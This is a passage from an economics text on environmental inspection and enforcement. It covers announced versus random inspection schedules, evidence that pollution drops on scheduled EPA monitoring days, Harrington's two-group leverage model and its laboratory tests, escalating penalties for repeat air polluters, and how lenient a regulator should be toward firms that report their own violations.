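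### Announcing the odds and announcing the date

An agency would usually rather have a clean river than catch a polluter, so the assumption so far, that the regulator gains whatever the factory loses, describes regulation poorly. In 1966, Michael Maschler changed the payoffs to reflect this preference and asked what happens if the inspector can announce a random inspection schedule and is sure to keep to it.

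When the inspector catches a violation, the regulator's loss is a (between 0 and 1) and the factory's loss is b. For one visit in four quarters and one intended dumping, von Stengel's formulas give the regulator an average loss of 3/(4 − a) without commitment and 3/(4 + b) with it.

The regulator uses the same probabilities in both cases, and only the factory's response differs. As in the one-period game, a committed regulator could make an indifferent factory obey by raising the odds of a visit very slightly, so in equilibrium the factory acts legally until the visit takes place. Maschler imagined a roulette wheel that decides in each period whether the inspector goes, with odds the factory can verify, so that the regulator can't save its visit for later.

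Announcing the odds of an inspection is very different from announcing its date. If the regulator tells the factory it will inspect in the third quarter, the factory dumps in another quarter. The table compares the three policies when a is 1/2 and b is 1.

| Regulator's policy | Factory dumps and gets away with it | Inspector catches dumping | Factory never dumps | Regulator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
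| Decides each quarter, without commitment | 77% | 17% | 6% | 0.86 |
| Announces the odds and keeps to them | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Announces the quarter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Even under the best of these policies, the factory dumps in 60% of years, because it can still wait for the visit and dump afterwards. A committed regulator got full compliance in the one-period game, but there it could always carry out another inspection. With two visits in four quarters, the share of years with dumping under a committed regulator falls to 3/11, or 27%, and with three to 1/15, or about 7%.

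The two fractions also extend Tsebelis's result about fines. Without commitment, the regulator's loss doesn't depend on the factory's penalty, b, so a higher fine doesn't help a regulator that decides afresh each quarter. A higher fine does help a regulator that can commit. Raising b from 1 to 6 cuts the 60% to 30%, and the regulator then waits until the last quarter to inspect 70% of the time.

This all assumes that the inspector never misses a violation and that the factory believes the announced odds. The second assumption is hard to satisfy because a factory inspected once a year cannot tell from experience whether the odds were 1/5 or 1/10.

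### A public calendar for air monitors

US air regulation provides a large test of announced inspection dates. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on airborne particles for every county. If a county exceeds them, its factories face tighter permits and the area can lose approval for highway projects. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a particle monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run every sixth day. Many sites therefore sample every sixth day, on a calendar the EPA publishes before the year begins.

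Under a fixed-risk model, monitoring every sixth day is a sensible way to save money. The cycle falls on each day of the week in turn, so the monitored days should be a fair sample of all days. The sample is no longer fair if anyone pollutes less on the scheduled days.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested this with data from a NASA satellite that passes over on both monitored and unmonitored days and estimates the particles in the air by how much sunlight they block. From 2001 to 2013, particle levels around 1,193 sites in 563 counties were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days in each cycle did not differ significantly from one another.

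It is hard to think of anything else that would follow a six-day cycle, and Zou's further checks make an innocent explanation even less likely. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly follow the same six-day calendar but measure hazardous pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 places where a six-day site closed, the gap was about 2.1% while the site was running and disappeared afterwards, because pollution rose on what would have been monitored days and hardly changed on the others. Somebody had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days without polluting more on the others to compensate.

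The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when the county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. There was no gap when the air had recently been far cleaner than that. If a county averages 14.5 on monitored days and its air is 7% worse on the other five days of each cycle, its true average is about 15.3, which exceeds the limit, but it is recorded as complying. This is an upper estimate for most places because it requires the gap to last for the whole averaging period and particles at ground level to vary in proportion to the satellite reading.

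It is much less clear who was responsible. Each satellite reading covers a square 10 kilometres wide at about 10:30 in the morning, which is too coarse to identify an individual factory. The EPA also judges counties by these monitors, so local governments have a motive too. Zou thinks it unlikely that factories produced the gap by themselves, because they would have to coordinate and they rarely have last month's readings. Local agencies have both the readings and a forecast.

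Zou found direct evidence that local governments contribute to the gap. Many issue public warnings on days of bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Among 6,232 such warnings between 2004 and 2013, a warning was 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. The difference is only about 100 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap, but it does show that officials timed warnings to the monitoring schedule.

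The evidence about firms is indirect. Counties with the largest gaps were more likely to have many jobs in wood-product manufacturing. Those plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they can easily postpone a day's work, whereas coal power plants often run around the clock. This pattern could arise because firms check the calendar themselves or because a local agency warns them the day before.

Zou sees two difficulties with the obvious remedy, a random schedule. Crews have to collect filters and take them to a laboratory, which is hard to do at short notice. If the EPA instead drew the dates at the start of the year and told only the local agencies, the agencies might pass them on to polluters. More frequent sampling looks more promising. Around sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zou did find some response around the every-third-day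 sites that were far from any daily monitor, so that frequency may not be enough there.

### Monitors that stop when the air gets worse

When a monitor samples every day, polluters can't plan around a sampling schedule, but someone still has to keep the monitor running. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, and traffic backed up for five days. A particle monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest outage in a decade. EPA investigators attributed the outage to an equipment malfunction. It began three days before the lanes closed, so either the timing was a coincidence or someone knew about the closure in advance.

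Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether the same monitor tended to be off when officials expected bad air, using the pollution alerts that state and local agencies issue from their own forecasts. Around the time of 21 alerts from 2007 to 2014, the monitor's rate of producing data fell by about 10 percentage points from its usual 88%, and by almost 29 points on the alert day and the day before. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, and a change as large as the real one appeared in 1.4% of the trials.

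Mu and colleagues then ran the test on 1,359 monitors for six pollutants in 167 counties. It flagged 11.7% of them at the 5% significance level. About 5% would be flagged by chance, and the excess came from monitors that ran less around alerts. Many of the flagged monitors may therefore be false positives, although they also report a stricter test that corrects for the number of monitors. The flagged monitors were clustered, with 23 out of 86 in Phoenix but very few in Chicago and Philadelphia, which had many monitors. Monitors in counties that had broken the federal limits were about 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged.

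The rules leave room for this. A monitor may miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings in each three-month period, and the EPA ignores the missing days when it calculates averages. Mu and colleagues set out the incentive in a small model. Each reading costs c to take, the agency pays a rising fine as it reports more violating days, and it pays a rising penalty as more days go missing. It reports every day only if

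(penalty for the first missing day) ≥ c + (extra fine for the last violating day).

While a monitor is within its allowance, the left side is close to zero, so an agency that considers only these costs will leave out some high-pollution days. Mu and colleagues used nearby monitors, satellite data and atmospheric models to estimate that fine particles were above 15 micrograms on 23% of the days missing from the suspicious monitors.

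State and local agencies, not firms, run these monitors, and the results don't prove that the agencies timed the outages to avoid recording pollution. EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies may take a monitor offline for maintenance so that it is ready for a bad spell. That would be an honest mistake, though a poor choice of timing, since the outages often included the alert day itself. Either way, the recorded average is too low. The EPA could reduce the problem without determining intent by filling in the missing days with estimates from nearby monitors or satellite data, which would remove most of the benefit of timing an outage.

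### A letter announcing more audits

*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) reports an experiment that the Norwegian environmental agency ran on real firms. In 2007 the agency began to check about 2,000 importers of manufactured goods from Asia, such as toys and electronics, for hazardous substances, under rules it had hardly enforced before. Telle helped the agency choose firms at random within groups of similar type and size, so that differences between them would reflect the agency's actions and not its suspicions. The firms didn't know they were part of an experiment.

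The agency carried out 534 audits by the end of 2010. In 114 of them, an official visited and filled in a form about the firm's products and its knowledge of the rules. In the other 420, the firm filled in the same form and mailed it in. Officials found violations in 54% of the on-site audits and 30% of the self-audits. Because visits were assigned at random, the true violation rate should have been about the same in both groups. Some self-auditing firms may have hidden violations, and others may not have known the rules well enough to recognize them.

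Before the audits began, the agency also wrote to some of the firms, chosen at random, to say that it would audit more importers and could report serious violations to the police. When officials later audited firms from both groups, those that had received the letter were no more likely to comply than those that had not.

The letter was a weak version of Maschler's idea, since it gave neither a date nor any odds, so its failure is weaker evidence against the idea than it may seem. The agency also normally responds to a first violation with a warning and punishes only firms that then fail to fix the problem. Telle thinks this is probably why the letter failed. In the four-quarter game, a penalty of zero would leave the factory nothing to lose by dumping until the inspector arrives. It may also be that managers didn't believe the letter, or that the firms that received it showed it to others.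 The experiment was also small, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Actual audits changed firms' behavior. Officials found violations in 26% of firms they had audited the year before, compared with 41% of firms they had not. The violation rate fell by 28 percentage points after a visit and 12 after a self-audit. It may have fallen because a firm that has already had its warning has more to fear from the next inspection, or because the visit taught the firm the rules. The agency recorded whether a firm was in violation but not how badly, so the audits may have ended minor lapses more often than serious ones.

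## Inspecting firms according to their record

Many firms comply with environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000) reports that in an average year, Connecticut officials issued notices for about 800 violations and imposed 21 penalties, which averaged $221. A known violation therefore cost a firm about $6 on average. Becker's model of offenders and Tsebelis's inspection game both imply that firms would always violate if they had nothing else to fear.

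Winston Harrington set out this puzzle in 1988, and economists now call it the Harrington paradox. He answered that a regulator can treat a firm according to its record, so that a violation found today raises the firm's costs in later periods. The Norwegian agency's warnings to first-time violators were a simple version of this approach.

### A lenient group and a strict group

Harrington's regulator sorts firms into two groups. Inspectors rarely visit the lenient group, but they move any violator they catch there to the strict group, where visits are more frequent and fines are higher. A firm in the strict group can return to the lenient group by passing an inspection. Cason and Gangadharan give formulas for the firm's costs in this model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*.

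Suppose complying costs a firm 10 per period. In the lenient group, an inspector comes with probability 0.1 and moves violators to the strict group without fining them. In the strict group, an inspector comes with probability 0.5 and fines violators 15. If the inspector finds the firm complying, the regulator returns it to the lenient group half the time. The firm's discount factor is 0.9, so a cost of 10 next period counts as 9 today.

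A firm that looked only at the current period would never comply. The expected fine is zero in the lenient group and 7.5 in the strict group, and complying costs 10 in both. To see what a more far-sighted firm would do, let L be its total discounted cost from now on if it starts in the lenient group, and S its total if it starts in the strict group. If it violates in the lenient group and complies in the strict group,

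L = 0.9 × (0.9L + 0.1S)

S = 10 + 0.9 × (0.25L + 0.75S).

The 0.25 is the chance that an inspector comes, multiplied by the chance that the firm then returns to the lenient group. Solving the equations gives L = 21.7 and S = 45.8. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones.

| Firm's policy | Total cost from the lenient group | Total cost from the strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 100 | 100 |
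| Always violate | 35.5 | 75 |
| Violate in the lenient group, comply in the strict group | 21.7 | 45.8 |

In the strict group, complying costs the firm 2.5 more this period than the expected fine. But it gives the firm a 25% chance of returning to the lenient group, where its future costs are 24.1 lower. That chance is worth 0.9 × 0.25 × 24.1 = 5.4 today, so the firm complies. In the lenient group, violating saves the firm 10, and the added risk of moving to the strict group costs it only about 2.2, so it violates.

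On average, the firm spends ten periods in the lenient group before an inspector catches it, then four in the strict group before it gets back, so it complies in 4 periods out of 14, or about 29%. It complies this often even though it never pays a fine, an effect economists call leverage.

Leverage is most useful when the law or politics keeps fines low. With a fine of 15, the regulator could also get 29% compliance by permanently choosing 29% of firms and inspecting them slightly more than two periods in three. With these numbers, that would take slightly fewer visits than using two groups. But if the law capped the fine at 9.5, those firms would rather pay it every period than spend 10 on complying. Under the two-group scheme, firms in the strict group would still comply, because complying would cost 5.25 more than the expected fine, just less than the 5.4 they gain from the chance of returning.

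A compliance rate of 29% is still far below the rates that Harrington wanted to explain. The regulator can raise it by making the strict group harder to leave. If a clean inspection returned the firm to the other group only 15% of the time, the firm would spend 57% of periods in the strict group and still comply there. At 10%, the chance of returning would no longer be worth the extra 2.5, and the firm would violate in both groups.

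The regulator needs to know firms' compliance costs to set these numbers well. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argues that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and their costs are known, and may not hold otherwise. In the example, when half of clean inspections lead to a return, any firm with a compliance cost below about 16.4 complies in the strict group. When only 15% do, the limit falls to about 10.2. A regulator that doesn't know firms' costs could therefore make the strict group so hard to leave that the firms it most needed leverage over stop complying.

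The scheme also depends on the agency committing to its inspection plan. Inspectors find a violation on every visit to the lenient group and never find one in the strict group, so an agency that decided afresh each period would move its inspectors to the lenient group. Firms in the strict group would then have less reason to comply.

Other economists have changed the rules for moving between groups. Greenberg's 1984 model of tax audits has a third group, for habitual offenders, which nobody can leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can greatly reduce violations, but that every firm eventually ends up in the third group if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator. Coria and Zhang (2015), in *The Harrington Paradox Squared*, propose that the regulator also consider whether a firm has adopted cleaner technology. In their model, this leads more firms to adopt it, and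 those firms violate less. A regulator could also consider whether the firm confessed.

### Other explanations for compliance

Heyes and Neil Rickman suggested in 1999 that agencies tolerate some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. An agency often enforces several rules at one plant, or one rule at several plants. Heyes gives an example with two rules, say one on air and one on water, where complying with either costs 15 and the largest fine for breaking either is 10. If the agency catches and fines every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the agency offers to ignore the water rule as long as the firm obeys the air rule, the firm accepts, because obeying the air rule costs 15, less than the 20 in fines. The firm then complies with one of the two rules instead of neither, and the agency imposes no fines.

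The same offer reduces compliance by a firm that could obey each rule for 8. Without the offer, that firm would obey both rules, but with it the firm obeys only one. The agency usually can't tell which kind of firm it is dealing with. Lawsuits by outsiders can also undo the bargain. If a neighbour can sue and make the firm pay 10 for its water pollution anyway, keeping the bargain costs the firm 25, which is more than the 20 it would pay for breaking both rules. Heyes warns that citizen lawsuits could reduce compliance in Harrington's model as well, since both models depend on the agency letting some known violators off.

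The paradox may also be less puzzling than it looks. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) examines enforcement data from Norway, where inspectors visit firms less than once a year and seldom fine the violators they find. Minor violations are common there, but serious ones seem fairly rare. Self-interested firms would behave in much the same way, because the agency treats minor violations leniently but credibly threatens serious violators with harsh punishment. Nyborg and Telle argue that economists should treat the paradox as a hypothesis, because the international evidence for it is also weak.

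Official compliance rates are unreliable because agencies usually count a firm as compliant until they can show that it isn't. Heyes cites a 1979 report by the US General Accounting Office, which estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air-pollution limits actually complied. Compliance rates also depend heavily on the measure used. An early White House study found that 65% of industrial sources violated their air-pollution limits, but that sources were in violation only 11% of the time.

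Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, put more weight on firms' sense of duty. They proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and, only if a firm keeps refusing to comply, move up a pyramid of sanctions, from warnings to fines, criminal penalties and finally the loss of a licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. This resembles Harrington's scheme, but Harrington's regulator is lenient at first so that it can threaten to withdraw the leniency. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that many firms comply because they believe they should, and that treating them as suspects can weaken this motive.

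Gray and Shadbegian (2005) report that researchers outside economics have also emphasized social norms and corporate culture to explain why firms comply so much. Heyes describes a more general version of the worry about distrust, the economist Bruno Frey's argument that people become less willing to do something voluntarily as others try harder to force them. If this holds for firms, more inspections could make selfish firms comply more but dutiful ones comply less.

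These accounts lead to different predictions about firms that inspectors rarely visit. In Harrington's example, these firms break the rules until an inspector catches them, whereas a firm that complies from duty would obey the rules even with little risk of punishment.

### Two groups in the laboratory

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model with 114 students at Purdue University, who played the firms. A computer inspected students in the lenient group 20% of the time and fined violators 50 experimental dollars. In the strict group, it inspected 50% of the time and fined violators 300. Each student made 61 decisions in seven series, which differed in the cost of complying and in the chance of returning to the lenient group after a clean inspection. After each period, the series had a 90% chance of continuing, which works like a discount factor of 0.9.

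The table shows how often students violated. The model predicts that they should always or never violate in each case.

| Cost of complying | Chance of return after a clean inspection | Lenient group: predicted | Lenient group: observed | Strict group: predicted | Strict group: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 100% | 73% | 0% | 22% |
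| 200 | 90% | 100% | 89% | 0% | 37% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 86% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 81% |

The two rows with a cost of 200 are the best test of leverage, because the expected fine in the strict group is only 150. Students violated 37% of the time when they had a good chance of returning to the lenient group, compared with 49% when they had a poor chance. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than the predicted jump from 0% to 100%. The chance of returning also affected violations at a cost of 375, where the model predicts no effect.

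These results give little support to the idea that people comply from duty. Students complied more than the model predicts in some cases, but less in others, and every student violated at least a third of the time. Cason and Gangadharan explain the results with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often. They also compare one case with an earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues, whose participants chose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of complying or violating. At Purdue, with a cost of 200 and a good chance of returning, compliance was 11% in the lenient group and 63% in the strict group, against 12% and 75% in the earlier experiment. Calling the choice a violation therefore doesn't seem to have made people more obedient, although the experiments differed in other ways too. A violation harmed nobody in the laboratory, so this is a weak test of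 whether managers feel a duty not to pollute.

In a more recent experiment, firms did comply far more than they would have if they cared only about their average earnings. *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance* (Baris, Gupta and Araral, 2025) reports nine sessions with 164 people in India, Singapore and Kazakhstan. Some participants played the regulator and could choose between a thorough audit and a cheap one that detected less. Firms complied this much even though the regulators chose the cheap audit in over 60% of rounds.

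Habit seems to explain much of this, because the best predictor of a firm's compliance was whether it was already complying. A thorough audit raised compliance at once, but the effect disappeared within about three rounds. Individual fines had no significant immediate effect, while a history of fines had a modest one. Compliance fell when the game became more complex, and presenting the choice in moral terms partly reversed the fall. The effect of moral framing suggests that firms comply partly out of duty, though dislike of risk could also raise compliance above what the selfish model predicts. Baris and colleagues recommend improving the quality of inspections before raising their number or the size of fines.

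### Escalating penalties for US air pollution

The EPA's enforcement of air-pollution rules resembles Harrington's scheme. It can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations as a high priority violator, and the plant then faces more inspections and higher fines until it has resolved every outstanding violation. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how effective this escalation is.

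Blundell and colleagues describe an oil refinery in Texas that leaked benzene in 2011, after pressure built up behind a valve that should have been open. The refinery became a high priority violator. In 2012 it had a small release similar to those before the leak, and regulators doubled the fine because of its status. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and returned to ordinary treatment in 2013.

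Blundell and colleagues' data cover 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. Plants invested in pollution control in 4.9% of the quarters they spent as ordinary violators and 17.5% of those they spent as high priority violators. This difference doesn't prove that tougher treatment caused the investment, because high priority violators may have had more urgent problems. The researchers therefore built a model in which plants weigh the cost of investing against the fines and scrutiny they can expect if they don't. They fitted the model to the data and used it to simulate other policies.

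| Simulated policy | Plants with high priority status | Average fines per plant each quarter | Average pollution damage per plant each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current escalation | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Equal fines for all violators, same total fines | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Equal fines for all violators, same total damage | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Double fines for high priority violators | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48 million |

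Without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its current level, regulators would have to collect 519% more in fines. These estimates are imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval for the higher fines of $1,465 to $6,750 per plant each quarter, but even the lower figure is more than four times the current average. The simulations without escalation remove the direct harm to a plant of being labelled a high priority violator, which may include damage to its reputation, so the results don't measure the effect of fines alone. They leave the inspection policy unchanged, so high priority violators still face more inspections. The data leave out small improvements in how plants operate, so the model can't show how these would change.

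The study supports only part of Harrington's theory. In the study's model, violations happen by chance and plants decide how soon to invest in fixing them, whereas Harrington's firms choose to violate while they are in the lenient group. During the study period, 88% of plants never left official compliance. If all plants behaved like the firm in Harrington's example, far more would have moved in and out of compliance. Low compliance costs, a sense of duty or undetected violations could each explain the difference.

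Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, argue that US regulators already punish frequent violators too harshly relative to others, if the aim is to minimize violations. Imposing a fine takes staff time, incurs legal expenses and causes political trouble, and an agency has to carry out its threats against frequent violators more often. Suppose one plant violates its limit six times a year and another once every two years. If the agency raises the average fine per violation by $1,000, it will fine the frequent violator about $6,000 more a year and the other plant only $500 more. Even if the frequent violator cuts three times as many violations in response, preventing each of its violations costs the agency four times as much.

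In data on US water pollution, Shimshack and Ward found that frequent violators responded more strongly to expected penalties than infrequent violators did. But once they included the cost of imposing penalties, a small increase in sanctions prevented ten times as many violations when regulators directed it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones. They don't claim that this ratio holds for other rules.

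Existing escalation could still have large benefits despite this result, because Shimshack and Ward consider only small changes from current practice. In the air-pollution simulations, doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced damage by only about 3%, while total fines rose by 13%. Shimshack and Ward's stronger challenge is to Harrington's assumption that fines cost the regulator nothing but have a legal limit. Water-pollution fines never come close to the legal maximum, so agencies limit them for other reasons, such as the cost of imposing them.

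## Rewarding firms that report their own violations

Regulators often treat a firm more leniently if it reports a violation before an inspector finds it. Some laws also punish firms for not reporting. In the US, failing to report a release of hazardous substances can lead to fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release itself. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how lenient a regulator should be and what it gains from leniency.

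### What a confession should cost

Suppose inspectors visit 20% of firms, always recognize a violation, and fine violators 50 (in thousands of dollars). A violator that stays silent expects to pay 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the regulator charges only 9.9 to a firm that confesses, and doesn't inspect it, confessing is cheaper. In general, if p is the chance of getting caught, s the fine for those caught and r the fine for those who confess, a violator confesses when

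r ≤ ps.

Deterrence hardly changes, because the average cost of violating falls only from 10 to 9.9. The table shows the effect on 1,000 firms whose gains from violating are spread evenly between 0 and 20.

| | No reduction for confessing | Fine of 9.9 for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that violate | 500 | 505 |
| Violators that confess | 0 | 505 |
| Inspections | 200 | 99 |
| Total fines | 5,000 | about 5,000 |

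The regulator halves its inspections because it visits only firms that report no violation. Kaplow and Shavell prove that for any enforcement scheme without self-reporting, there is one with self-reporting that produces the same behavior at lower cost. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay 9.9 for certain instead of facing a one-in-five chance of paying 50.

The reduction has to be large when the chance of getting caught is small, and in this example it has to be 80%. If the regulator only halved the fine, to 25, no firm would confess. Kaplow and Shavell suspected that many real reductions are too small for this reason.

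Confessions also take staff time. Each one saves the agency an inspection with probability p, but the agency must always process a payment, which it would otherwise do only if it caught the firm. If firms have a 20% chance of getting caught, the scheme saves money only if processing a payment costs less than a quarter as much as an inspection. It saves little when one official watches many people at once, because a police officer has to stay at the roadside even if one driver admits to speeding. It saves most when the agency already knows about the harm and is looking for the culprit, since one confession ends the search.

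A regulator that adopts self-reporting may also want to change how often it inspects. Raising the inspection rate costs less under self-reporting because the regulator inspects only firms that report no violation, but each firm it deters from violating adds to that group. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, find that the best policy with self-reporting can therefore produce more or less compliance than the best policy without it, depending on how competitive the industry is and whether larger firms cost more to inspect. In their model, society is better off with self-reporting even when compliance falls.

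### Promises the regulator has to keep

If every violator reports itself, all the firms that don't report are compliant, and the 99 inspections find no violations. The regulator then has the same commitment problem as in the one-period inspection game, and if it cancelled the inspections, violators would stop reporting themselves.

Self-reporting can still partly work despite this problem. Suppose, as in the earlier game, that an inspection costs the regulator 5 and an undetected violation costs it 50. A regulator that decides afresh each time will keep inspecting only if at least one in ten silent firms is a violator. With 495 compliant firms, 55 violators therefore stay silent and the other 450 confess. Inspectors visit 19.8% of silent firms, which makes silence and confession equally costly for violators.

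Confessions are harder to get if the regulator might break its promise of leniency. Confessing saves the firm only 0.1, so the firm will stay silent if it thinks the chance of being charged the full fine of 50 after confessing is more than about 1 in 400. If the firm puts that chance at 10%, the regulator has to lower the promised fine to about 5.5 to get a confession.

The regulator may also have no control over some of the costs of confessing. Suppose neighbours will sue the firm for 20 if they learn of the violation. Confessing then costs 29.9, while silence costs 0.2 × 70 = 14 on average. Even if the regulator waived the fine, it would have to pay the firm slightly more than 6 to get it to confess. A confession can also damage the firm's record, for example by moving the firm to the strict group in a scheme like Harrington's.

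### Firms that prefer not to know

A firm can report only the violations it knows about. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't realize a chemical it uses is on the list of regulated toxic substances. This may be an honest mistake, but a firm can also choose not to find out, which is known as strategic ignorance.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a firm's buried tank is leaking, and a survey to check costs 1.5. If the tank is leaking and the firm hasn't checked, it expects to pay 10 in fines. If it checks and reports the leak, it pays 9.9. The survey therefore saves an average of 0.03 in fines, so a firm that considers only fines won't pay for it.

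A lower fine of 5 for confessing would make the survey just worth its cost, because 0.3 × (10 − 5) = 1.5. But firms that violate on purpose could also confess and pay only 5, and in the example with 1,000 firms, the number of violators would rise from 505 to 750. A reduction large enough to encourage firms to look for violations weakens deterrence, because one that leaves deterrence unchanged gives them almost no reason to look.

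Firms have even less reason to look for violations if the law punishes unknowing violators less. If a firm that didn't know about its leak pays only 20 when caught, it pays 4 on average by staying ignorant, compared with 9.9 for finding the leak and confessing, so it would refuse even a free survey.

The regulator can avoid this problem by requiring the survey and fining firms that skip it, since an inspector can check whether a survey took place without digging up the tank. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (2025) favours a similar approach, requiring specific compliance programmes by law and giving no reduction in fines for having them. A firm could still commission a poor survey, so the regulator would have to specify the survey method.

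### Hiding, waiting and profiting from leniency

A firm that knows about its violation may spend money to hide it. Suppose a factory can build a concealed outlet for 3, which cuts its chance of getting caught from 20% to 10%. If the fine for getting caught is 50, violating then costs 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 8, so the factory would rather hide the violation than confess and pay 9.9. If the regulator lowers the fine for confessing to 7.9, the factory confesses instead. This avoids wasteful spending on concealment and barely changes deterrence, since violating already cost the factory only 8.

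The economist Robert Innes identified this benefit of self-reporting in papers published in 1999 and 2001, which Rablen and Samuel summarize. He also pointed out that firms that confess always clean up the damage, while firms without self-reporting clean up only when caught. If the chance of getting caught were 20%, those firms would leave four in five spills uncleaned.

A firm that intends to report a violation may still wait, because delay postpones the cost. *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (de Véricourt, Sun and Wang, 2018) describes a model in which violations happen at random, as when equipment breaks, and only the firm knows about them at first. In this model, the cheapest policy for the regulator is to inspect periodically and offer a reward for reporting, which can be a subsidy or a reduced penalty. The reward shrinks steadily until the next inspection, then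 returns to its highest level.

Suppose inspections are 100 days apart and each day of delay is worth 0.1 to the firm. The reward starts at 10 and falls by 0.1 a day. A firm whose pipe bursts on day 40 gets 6 if it reports at once. If it waits ten days, it gets a reward of 5 and gains 1 from the delay, for the same total of 6. If the reward fell slightly faster, the firm would do strictly better by reporting at once.

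This policy suits accidents because a firm can't choose when a pipe bursts by chance. The factory in the four-quarter game could choose when to dump, which let it exploit a known inspection date. If a firm could time a burst pipe in the same way, a cash reward would give it a reason to break the pipe just after an inspection.

When firms do choose their violations, leniency can increase the harm. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* models corporations that face weak enforcement and find misconduct profitable. Reducing fines for corporations that confess usually ends the misconduct sooner, but it also makes the misconduct more profitable, so the corporation does more of it while it lasts. Suppose a firm would have dumped 10 loads a month for a year before getting caught. If the reduction leads it to dump 20 loads a month and confess after eight months, the total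 rises from 120 loads to 160.

Kaplow and Shavell avoid this result by setting the fine for confessing almost equal to what a silent violator expects to pay. An agency that doesn't know the chance of getting caught can easily set that fine too low. The agency can also encourage confessions by raising what a silent violator expects to pay. If whistleblower protection raised the chance of getting caught from 20% to 30%, the agency could charge nearly 15 for a confession, and violating would cost more than before. The 2025 paper finds that higher fines and better detection are less likely to backfire than reduced fines.

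### More incidents or more candour

When a regulator makes reporting more attractive, it usually gets more reports, which can look like a decline in safety. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, express the number of reports from a plant as

reports = z × ρ × E,

where E is the number of incidents, ρ the share that staff notice, and z the share of those that managers report. A plant with 20 incidents that notices 80% and reports 75% of those files 12 reports. If it files 16 the next year, it may have had about 27 incidents, or it may have had 20 again and reported every one it noticed.

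French nuclear plants must report any event that meets the safety authority's criteria. Most of these events are minor. One company, EDF, owns all 58 reactors, but each plant's managers decide what to report. A report can lead to compulsory investment and may also hurt managers if their pay depends on incident counts. Hiding an event can lead to prosecution or a public backlash. Greenpeace activists invaded the Fessenheim plant in 2014 after it became known that managers had understated the severity of an incident.

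Since 2006, every French department (a unit of local government) with a nuclear plant has had to fund a local commission to monitor it. Local politicians hold at least half the seats, and the rest go to environmental groups, plant unions and knowledgeable residents. The commissions question managers, inform the public and, if they can afford it, hire independent experts, but they can't punish anyone. Their budgets ranged from €4,000 to €198,000 a year.

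Bizet and colleagues tested whether plants reported more when their commission had more money, using 234 yearly records from 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015. A simple comparison could mislead, because a department may give more money to a commission whose plant worries it. The researchers therefore used errors in the departments' revenue forecasts. When a department collected more than it had forecast, its commission tended to get a larger budget two years later, for reasons presumably unrelated to the plant.

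An extra €1,000 led to between 0.06 and 0.14 more reports per reactor each year, depending on the version of the analysis. This is roughly 0.4% to 1.1% of the average of 13. The higher estimates come from versions that control for lasting differences between sites or reactors, and are significant only at the 10% level.

To find out whether incidents had risen too, Bizet and colleagues looked at automatic shut-downs, which managers can't hide because the reactor stops producing electricity. Larger budgets had no significant effect on these shut-downs or on the amount of electricity lost to unplanned stops and overlong maintenance. The researchers conclude that the commissions made managers report more, without making the plants safer or more dangerous.

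The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears. Shut-downs rose by an estimated 0.6% or so of their average for each extra €1,000. That rise isn't statistically significant, but some of the extra reports could still reflect extra incidents. Unplanned uses of emergency safeguard systems, which are also hard to hide, fell by 0.028 per €1,000. Bizet and colleagues call the effect small, but the average was only 0.21 a year, so another €8,000 would have eliminated these events if the estimate were right. The main result also doesn't hold when the researchers measure budgets on a logarithmic scale.

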